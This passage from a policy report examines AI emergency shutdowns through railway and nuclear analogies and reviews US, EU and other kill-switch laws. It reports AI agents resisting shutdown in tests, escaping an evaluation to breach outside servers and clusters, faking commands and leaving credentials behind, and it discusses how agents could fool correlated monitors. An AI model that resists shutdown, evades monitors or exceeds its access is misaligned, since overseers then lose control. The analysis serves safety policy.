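The railways also gave detonators to everyone likely to be near an obstruction, including gatekeepers, so the person who saw the danger could stop a train without finding a manager. An 1868 law gave passengers a way to alert the crew but no way to apply the brakes themselves. On current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform, where passengers can leave more safely.

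A developer and its data center operator could divide authority in much the same way. If the developer rents the whole hall, its authenticated request should work like the alarm at a platform, and the operator's staff should carry it out at once. In a shared hall, the request would go to someone at the operator who can see which other customers a power cut would affect and decide whether to proceed. The two companies would have to agree on this beforehand, along with a time limit for the decision.

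People who raise an alarm also need a reply. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Ten years later, around 100 passengers got themselves off a train at Clapham Common. In both cases the alarm worked, but nobody told the passengers that the crew had received it. An employee who reports strange behavior by AI agents should likewise get a prompt reply that names the person dealing with it.

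Letting anyone trigger an alarm invites misuse. Greater Anglia, a British train operator, counted 219 malicious alarm activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Railways evidently tolerate this. An outage in a large data hall would cost far more, which is a reason to authenticate requests to cut power, but not to make it harder to end a single job.

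### Reactors that trip without waiting for a decision

Engineers make much of the decision to shut down a nuclear reactor before the plant starts. In an example from a training text by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, a safety analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, and that number becomes a limit in the plant's operating rules.

*Technical specifications*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires automatic equipment to correct a problem before a nuclear reactor exceeds a safety limit. The equipment can do this with a trip, also called a scram, which rapidly stops the chain reaction. If the reactor exceeds a safety limit anyway, the company running it must shut it down.

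The regulation also requires the company to shut the reactor down or follow an approved remedy if the safety equipment falls below the minimum for safe operation, even if nothing dangerous has happened. The rules for one older plant, published by the NRC, allowed eight hours to reach hot shutdown and another 30 to reach cold shutdown.

This may be the most useful reactor rule for AI developers because it can be applied without measuring misbehavior. A company could require staff to restore coverage within one hour or pause the work if its monitoring covers less than a set share of an agent's actions.

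People can also stop a reactor before the automatic equipment does. The NRC's *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual*, a 2013 training text, describes typical practice at American plants. The unit supervisor normally approves every action that changes the nuclear reaction, but operators don't need approval in an emergency. All licensed operators are expected to take conservative action in abnormal conditions, including shutting the reactor down by hand (a manual scram). The shift manager, the senior management representative on duty, is responsible for the plant's overall safety, so nobody has to call headquarters before stopping the reactor.

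A reactor crew is always on shift. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the regulator added a technical adviser to help the crew interpret abnormal conditions. A developer could similarly pair the security engineer on duty with someone who studies model behavior. Both should watch hazardous tests as they run, rather than being on call at home.

When an unexpected alarm sounds, operators take any immediate actions it requires and check it against other instruments. They complete the written response even if the alarm clears by itself. They can disable an alarm that keeps sounding without good reason, but they have to track the fault and, where necessary, check the reading another way. Developers could adopt this practice for noisy monitors, since an alarm that staff routinely ignore gives less protection than they think.

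### Voting among alarms

Reactor protection systems commonly measure the same quantity several times and trip when enough of the readings agree. In two-out-of-three voting, any two of three alarms can trigger a stop. If each alarm independently makes an error with probability *e*, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³

The first term covers the three ways exactly two alarms can be wrong, and the second covers all three being wrong. If each alarm misses 10% of dangers, the group misses 2.7% + 0.1% = 2.8%. If each gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless cases, the group trips falsely in about 0.03% of them.

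In one-out-of-two voting, either alarm can trigger the stop. If each alarm independently misses 10% of dangers, the system misses only those that both miss, or 10% × 10% = 1%. If each alarm also has an independent 1% chance of a false trip, the system's chance of a false trip is 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

These figures are based on the assumption that the alarms err independently. Suppose instead that half of each alarm's errors occur in cases where every alarm errs, and the rest remain independent.

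| Votes needed for a stop | Dangers missed, independent alarms | False trips, independent alarms | Dangers missed, half the errors shared | False trips, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm alone | 10% | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| One out of two | 1% | 2% | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| Two out of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| Two out of two | 19% | 0.01% | 14.7% | 0.5% |

Two-out-of-three voting reduces false trips by a factor of more than 30 when the alarms are independent, but only halves them when the alarms share errors. Adding more alarms of the same kind can't bring the share of missed dangers below 5%, because they all miss the same 5%.

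Monitors built on similar models are likely to share errors in this way. An agent that learns to fool one might fool all three, which would be far worse than the table suggests.

Whether the alarms' errors are independent or shared could change whether a stop is justified. In the earlier example, one run in 100,000 was dangerous, and a workload stop required an alarm at least 1% likely to be true. A single alarm with these error rates would be true about 0.09% of the time. Two-out-of-three voting raises that to about 3.2% if the alarms are independent, which is enough to stop the run. If half the errors are shared, voting raises it to only about 0.19%, which is below the threshold.

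The votes should therefore come from different kinds of evidence, such as transcripts, network logs and records of credential use. One-out-of-two voting would suit small stops during hazardous tests, where missing an attack does much more harm than losing a run. Two-out-of-three voting makes more sense for a power cut because a needless shutdown is so expensive.

Voting also depends on every alarm working. If one of three alarms fails silently and stopping still takes two votes, both remaining alarms must vote to stop, and the system misses 19% of dangers even if the alarms are independent. Counting the broken alarm as a vote to stop reduces the misses to 1% but causes more false trips. In a 1980 letter, the NRC explained that its standard rules generally require all redundant safety components to be working, so that a single failure doesn't disable the protection.

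### Where AI differs from a reactor

Everyone in a control room can read the same pressure gauge, and engineers know roughly what happens above the limit. AI developers have no comparable gauge for misbehavior. A monitor's suspicion score depends on the model that produces it, and nobody has shown which score corresponds to a given chance of serious harm.

Some rules for AI are more like a reactor's pressure limit, such as OpenAI's automatic stop when a model in training contacts the internet. The comparison with reactors is therefore much stronger for forbidden actions than for suspected motives.

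Reactor staff also face unclear cases. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)* notes that explicit time limits apply when certain components are plainly broken, but that other decisions are "not so clear-cut". For unfamiliar technology, a July 2025 draft of safety requirements from the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, calls for limits that start out conservative and are adjusted after operators gain experience. AI developers could likewise set strict limits for a new model and relax them only after reviewing its record.

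A reactor also has a known safe state. The Code of Federal Regulations refers to the ability to shut it down and keep it in "a safe shutdown condition", which includes cooling the fuel after the chain reaction stops. An AI research job is easier to stop in one respect, because a halted program doesn't need cooling. But responders may not know whether they have found every copy, stolen password or program that the agents left behind.

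Stopping is sometimes less safe than continuing. A nuclear fuel reprocessing plant that exceeds a safety limit doesn't have to shut down if doing so would "further reduce the margin of safety". The same exception would make sense for an AI system that helps run a hospital or power network, provided staff have decided beforehand how to limit its actions while it keeps working.

The biggest difference from these industries is that an AI system may resist being stopped. As Perez writes, a train resists only through its momentum. In Schlatter's shutdown tests, most models were more likely to resist when researchers moved the instruction to allow a shutdown into the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that outrank a user's message.

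Models seem to resist shutdown less often in ordinary circumstances. Perez cites a test using realistic, harmless situations in which models resisted about 16% of the time, far below the highest rates in scenarios designed to provoke resistance. Neither figure measures how often models resist shutdown in real use.

Responders can stop the program that carries out a model's actions, whatever the model writes, as long as agents can't access the controls. Reactor designers protect a trip system from heat and mechanical failure, but AI developers may also have to protect their controls from agents that look for the password.

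### Protecting people who stop in good faith

London's railway byelaws forbid anyone to activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause", and pranksters can be fined. A passenger who reasonably mistakes steam for smoke should not be penalized. The same standard is sensible for stopping AI systems, as long as managers judge the decision by what the person knew at the time.

Judging a stop by its result would punish good decisions. At the 1% threshold for a workload stop, 99 out of 100 stops that were right to order turn out to be needless. An engineer reprimanded for each of those will soon wait until nearly certain, regardless of the written policy.

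Nuclear guidance addresses the pressure to keep plants running. The IAEA recommends that plants give safety priority over production and encourage a "no blame" culture. An NRC rule refers to quality-assurance staff having "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety. For an AI developer, this means that whoever decides whether to stop a run should not earn a bonus for finishing it on time.

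An operator's night manager needs protection as well. The contract could free the operator from liability for any stop it carries out after verifying the developer's request, even if the alarm proves false. This protection shouldn't cover someone who knowingly raises a false alarm. The companies should still record who ordered each stop and why, which would discourage pranks and help staff improve the triggers.

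### Practice before the emergency

Operators need training as well as protection. According to the NRC's manual, reactor operators have to pass an examination every year and work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Those who work fewer shifts need at least 40 hours on shift under an active operator's instruction before they can resume their duties. The IAEA draft also requires simulator training for accidents.

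A developer could allow people on the on-call list only if they have stopped a realistic test run in the past three months. Some drills should be false alarms, so that staff learn that they won't get into trouble for a needless stop. Others should disable the normal stop command, forcing the team to contact the data-center operator and check whether the machines stopped.

### What must be true before a restart

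A stop can also fail after the people responsible for it have left. In July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. The lead locomotive caught fire that night, and firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air brakes then slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

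Regulators responded with rules on how to secure a stopped train. AI responders need similar rules, because keys and code left behind by some of OpenAI's agents later helped others regain access. Before declaring the system stopped, responders should revoke credentials, remove programs the agents left running and look for remaining copies.

Restarting requires a separate decision. After a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the company must notify the NRC, record the cause and explain how it will prevent a recurrence. The company may not resume operation until the NRC authorizes it. An AI developer could at least require that someone who isn't responsible for the run's schedule approve a restart.

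Aviation regulators also attach conditions to a return to service. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes and lifted the order 20 months later, after specifying the corrections each plane needed before flying again. After two battery incidents on the Boeing 787, airlines had to modify the battery system before resuming flights. Neither grounding had a fixed end date or depended on completing the accident investigation.

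This is encouraging for AI developers, who may never fully explain why a model misbehaved, but they still need evidence that their fix works. OpenAI's rebuilt package server kept agents off the internet for less than a day after evaluations resumed in July. A better test before restarting would have let a few closely monitored agents based on the same model try to escape through the rebuilt server before hundreds of others got access.

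## Government orders and laws on shutting down AI systems

After a nuclear reactor exceeds a safety limit, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides when it may run again. No US agency has comparable authority over an AI model. But in June 2026, the US government used export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw two models at very short notice.

### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Three days after the Fable 5 release, according to Perez, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. He cites an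 Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

The department sent the order directly to Anthropic, which cut off its users. A government doesn't have to find a data center or persuade its owner if the developer controls every copy of a model and obeys. But an order about foreign nationals is an odd way to make an emergency stop, because Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had known which users were American, and the order might not have stopped agents working unattended inside a laboratory.

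The order followed a concern about what people might do with a model, not an alarm about the model's own misbehavior. The government cited a demonstrated method of getting past the safeguards. It disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Perez notes that it has not published the order or stated its legal basis.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. If it was right about the other models, the order prevented little harm, because an attacker could have switched to one of them the same day. Outsiders can't judge this without the government's evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

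The government had begun to loosen its restrictions by June 26, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on July 1, after training a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. The restart was better designed than the stop because Anthropic had fixed the fault the government had complained about. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations six days later without having explained why its agents kept leaving their test environment.

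That month the government also pressed OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed under protest, although its agreements with the government were voluntary. An executive order signed a week before the Anthropic directive directs officials to design a voluntary scheme for showing the government new models before release, but it gives nobody the power to halt a model.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

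The table compares three bills introduced in Congress since the June order with a British proposal and an earlier Californian bill.

| Proposal | Whom it would bind | Who could order a stop | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers of very large models, and operators of computing clusters | The company itself | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| Amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Data-center operators | The secretary of state | Had no government endorsement in May 2026 |
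| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Large companies that sell access to AI systems | The homeland security secretary | In a House committee in late November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of the most capable models | The commerce secretary | Not yet passed by the House; one sponsor outlined changes in November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Companies that sell advanced models in the US | The company itself | One senator blocked a fast-track attempt in September 2026 |

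The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company only if it runs a large AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the system must also have taken computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A cloud company that sells access to a developer's model could meet these tests, but a data center landlord that only rents out space and power would not.

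Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The homeland security secretary would write the detailed rules within 90 days, working through the department's cybersecurity agency. The secretary would also have to consider graduated measures, including slowing a model, reducing its computing power, disabling one ability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

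The secretary could order any of the four measures after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
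- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Only the second kind requires harm. For example, the July agents' faked commands were small tests, but they might have counted as concealment if they had occurred in ordinary use. The term "intention" will be hard to apply because no interpretability tool can yet establish what a model intends.

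Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) quotes a supporter, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that the government could act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". However, the bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the passage on the technical abilities that companies must maintain. To issue an order, the secretary has to find that an incident has already happened. An alarm that is 60% likely to be true could justify a facility shutdown under the threshold rule and still not be enough for an order under this bill.

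A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and records, tell affected users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The agency must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other means. Verification is a sensible requirement because OpenAI at first missed a leftover checkpoint in July.

The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. If the secretary hasn't answered five days after that, the request fails automatically. The order stays in force throughout. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

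A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order, and up to $2 million for other violations. A company that barely qualifies earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would be ruinous. One that earns $20 billion a year would make $20 million in about nine hours, and might be tempted to pay the fine while it argued its case.

### The two cases that prompted the bill

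Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face breach and to the June order, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The bill's text probably doesn't fit either case.

The bill covers an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, while the bill covers systems offered to third parties.

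A government lawyer might still argue that the testing exemption doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent running commands on another company's servers has left that environment. But OpenAI could reply that ExploitGym was "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Congress could settle this by exempting tests only while they stay contained. Otherwise, the emergency power may not apply to the hazardous evaluations where the clearest failures of 2026 took place.

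The German broadcaster DW found a similar gap in the industry's promise to show American authorities new AI tools before release. The promise is voluntary, doesn't require a kill switch, and wouldn't stop a model that is still in testing.

The bill would also have been a poor basis for the June order. The government complained that people could get past the safeguards, but the bill doesn't list bypassing safeguards as a covered incident. The secretary would have had to argue that a model tricked into helping a hacker is pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. That argument might succeed, but it would be almost as awkward as using an export law.

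### What the other American bills would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power could apply to training runs that the AI Kill Switch Act may not cover. But the threshold is high, and it seems very unlikely that an official would have considered it met on June 27, when OpenAI's agents were scanning a network and passing notes.

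The bill would also require developers to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*). Outside review could be the bill's most useful contribution to an emergency stop, because officials could ask someone other than the developer about the evidence.

The AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch but let the developer decide whether to use it. Senator John Kennedy tried to pass it on September 16 by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Senator Rand Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because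 he thought another study would cause delay.

Paul's worry about scope is reasonable, though a threshold like the one in the House bill would largely resolve it. A larger problem is that companies that can shut a system down may choose not to. OpenAI's staff could have ended the ExploitGym run on June 27 but advised against it. A law that requires companies to be able to shut a system down, without specifying when they must, wouldn't have changed their decision.

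All of these bills expire if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. Lieu wants his bill passed before then. House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking post on November 18, which should help him if he has to reintroduce it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the incoming Democratic majorities will be at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

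Those majorities may not be enough. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that President Trump said before the election he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost control. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, an override would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That is possible, because AI is one of the few subjects on which both parties have sponsored the same bills, but a federal power to shut down AI systems seems unlikely in early 2027 without the president's support.

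### Reports that arrive after the incident

The American state laws on the most capable models require developers to report incidents, but not to shut down their systems. The table shows how long a developer has to report an incident after learning of it. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European deadlines come from a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

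| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial services department |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

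In July, agents needed about 24 hours to get from their first theft of Hugging Face's secrets to administrator-level access in several computing clusters, so a report due within 24 hours could have arrived just as they finished. The reporting period also starts only when the developer knows about the incident. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on July 20, a week after Hugging Face had ended it. If all three rules had applied, reports would have been due on July 23 in New York, July 25 in Europe and August 4 in California. OpenAI announced the breach publicly on July 21, before any of those deadlines.

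California might not have required a report of the breach. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the breach might have qualified, but a company's lawyers could easily conclude that it didn't. New York uses the same wording.

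None of these rules requires a report to the data-center operator. The state agencies that receive reports can't do much with them during an incident because, as Perez notes, neither state's law gives anyone authority to interrupt the model. The reports can still help officials notice that incidents are becoming more common. To alert operators during an incident, lawmakers would need a separate rule, such as a duty to telephone the operator of any affected rented data hall within an hour. The operator could then have its staff ready before anyone asked it to cut the power.

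### Seven binding stop rules out of forty

The best-known legal stop requirement is Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It requires high-risk AI systems to let a human overseer interrupt them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. The system's supplier must build in the stop procedure, and staff at the organization using the system carry it out. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest, and Article 14 wouldn't automatically cover agents in a developer's internal test.

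European authorities have separate powers over what companies sell. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore use published law to do roughly what the US government did in June. But these powers apply to a model's presence on the market, and no EU official has the power to press the stop button in a running system.

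Perez looked for rules on halting AI systems in forty laws, standards and company policies from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. He counted a rule if it lets an authority order a halt, requires a company to carry one out, or requires a system to be built so that someone can halt it. Seven of the forty contain a binding rule of this kind.

Seven of the fifteen national and regional instruments have a binding stop rule, so the proportion across all forty makes the law look weaker than it is. The other twenty-five include thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots, which deal mainly with users in distress. The remaining twelve are international agreements, technical standards or company commitments, most of which were never meant to bind anyone.

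Those seven rules are limited in what they can stop. California's law on labeling AI-generated content gives a provider 96 hours to revoke a license if the licensee changes the system so that it can no longer add the label. The two entries from China let regulators suspend services, mainly to control information. But China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI also require a provider to limit or stop a service when it discovers a major security threat, and to keep the records. Korea's new AI law lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

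Just three of the seven are aimed at a system that is already running:

- *The EU AI Act* relies on the company using the system to stop it.
- *Korea's older law on intelligent information services* lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. A company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in practice, because the power is spread across the whole government and no dedicated organization stands behind it.
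- *Vietnam's AI law*, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and notify the authorities, who can also demand a suspension themselves. Perez considers this the most complete national division of responsibilities.

None of the forty laws Perez counted lets anyone halt an AI system through its servers, processors or power supply. He left out laws that regulate existing activities, so his count excludes rules such as the Texas law on disconnecting large electricity users. General emergency powers might also apply to a data center. The June order shows that a government in a hurry will look for a law it can adapt, but an operator's night manager who receives such an order will not be able to tell whether it is lawful.

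### Proposals that reach the data center

California nearly closed that gap in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to be able to enact a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model, and every derivative under their control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would use it and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill would also have required operators of computing clusters to have a shutdown capability for large customers. Perez writes that the bill's measures don't cover servers, hardware or power. However, the duty on operators, which he mentions in a note, would have brought a cloud company into the escalation chain.

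Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost without considering whether people would use them in risky settings. The AI Kill Switch Act is open to a similar criticism. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for hacking and loses control of it. The firm would be too small to meet the act's revenue test. The act would cover the original developer, but that developer would have no control over the adapted copy.

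A British amendment would let the secretary of state order the closure of an AI system, or of the data center that hosts it, if the system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. The MP Alex Sobel proposed it with the campaign group Control AI, and eleven MPs supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular emergency exercises. After an incident, they would have to take corrective measures and set up monitoring before resuming operations.

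The exercises are the most valuable part. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor any of OpenAI's published rules requires them, and they would quickly expose a missing telephone number or a breaker that staff couldn't reach. The duties would be useful even if ministers never used the power, since a developer could ask the operator to use the same equipment.

The amendment is weaker on evidence and speed. The secretary of state would depend on others to report the danger, most likely the developer's staff, who may be in another country. The government would also have to give operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court. Against agents that can take over several clusters in a day, this would work only if the shutdown went ahead while the court considered the challenge. The AI Kill Switch Act explicitly provides for this in its own appeals process,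 and British ministers would be wise to do the same if they ever adopt the idea.

### Should a government be able to order a stop?

The best argument for letting officials order a shutdown is that they could consider everyone's losses, while an operator that would suffer only part of the harm from an incident has reason to wait too long. Companies may also be unable to stop a system even when they want to. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the House bill, says no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

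A lawful order would also help an operator that is willing to act but afraid of how its other customers will react. The operator could defend cutting a tenant's power much more easily if a minister had ordered it than if another tenant's engineer had asked for it. The bills in Congress mostly wouldn't provide this benefit, because their orders would go to the developer or to a company selling access to its model.

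Supporters also cite opinion polls. Lieu's office cites one in which 86% of voters favored a guaranteed shutdown capability, and Steinhauser cites one in which 81% wanted candidates who support AI safety. Advocacy groups commissioned or published both polls, and few people would tell a pollster that they oppose being able to shut down AI. The results may sway members of Congress, but they don't show who should have the authority to order a shutdown.

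Opponents worry that a government would misuse the power to order shutdowns. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that under the bill, the Trump administration would decide when to use it. This concern is serious because the bill defines a covered incident broadly. AI systems often do things their developers didn't intend, so a hostile official could probably find a loss of control at any large company. The bill requires the response to be proportionate, makes the secretary report to Congress and allows an appeal in court. But it sets no end date for an order, and a company could lose most of its customers before a court ruled.

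But governments can already do this with fewer safeguards, as the June order shows. A statute with published triggers and a right of appeal would be an improvement, and is broadly what Anthropic asked for. However, it would restrain officials only if they had to use it, and the AI Kill Switch Act would not stop them from using export controls again. Congress could fix both weaknesses by making the new power the only route for an emergency stop and having each order lapse after a few days unless a court extends it.

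Economic disruption is a narrower objection. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the question of how businesses would keep operating if the government ordered a model off. Businesses faced this problem in June, when the order cut off every customer of both models, including those nobody suspected of wrongdoing. The graduated measures in the House bill would help, because suspending one pattern of use or moving customers to an earlier model is far less disruptive than a shutdown. But hospitals and power companies would still need the kind of fallback that O'Brien and colleagues propose, whoever gave the order.

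The objection that officials would act too slowly or on poor information is harder to answer. Under the House bill, a developer has 15 days to report an incident, and the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before giving an order. The secretary can act before the report arrives, but only after learning of the incident some other way. Acting quickly also doesn't guarantee good judgment. The government acted within three days of Fable 5's release, and Anthropic still disputes that there was anything new to worry about.

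This objection is decisive for a live alarm, because nobody in Washington will understand a scan of OpenAI's research network at 2 a.m. better than OpenAI's own staff. But many decisions take longer. A company may refuse for weeks to withdraw a dangerous model, or want to restart one before explaining what went wrong. An agency can gather evidence in that time, and it doesn't lose revenue while the model is off. Government power is best suited to these slower decisions, and the first shutdown is best left to monitors and on-call staff.

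Bill Gates thinks the debate is premature. According to Giella, he told NBC News that AI systems can't yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead. OpenAI's agents had already taken control of other companies' computers in July, but responders stopped them once they knew what they were dealing with, so Gates is right that the agents could still be controlled.

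He also has a point about putting monitoring first. In July, nearly all of the delay before the first stop came before any alert. A legal duty to monitor would have addressed most of that delay, while a duty to maintain a switch would have addressed almost none of it. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would ask the government's standards institute for guidelines on tracking agents in real time and revoking their access, but it would not mandate the monitoring he wants.
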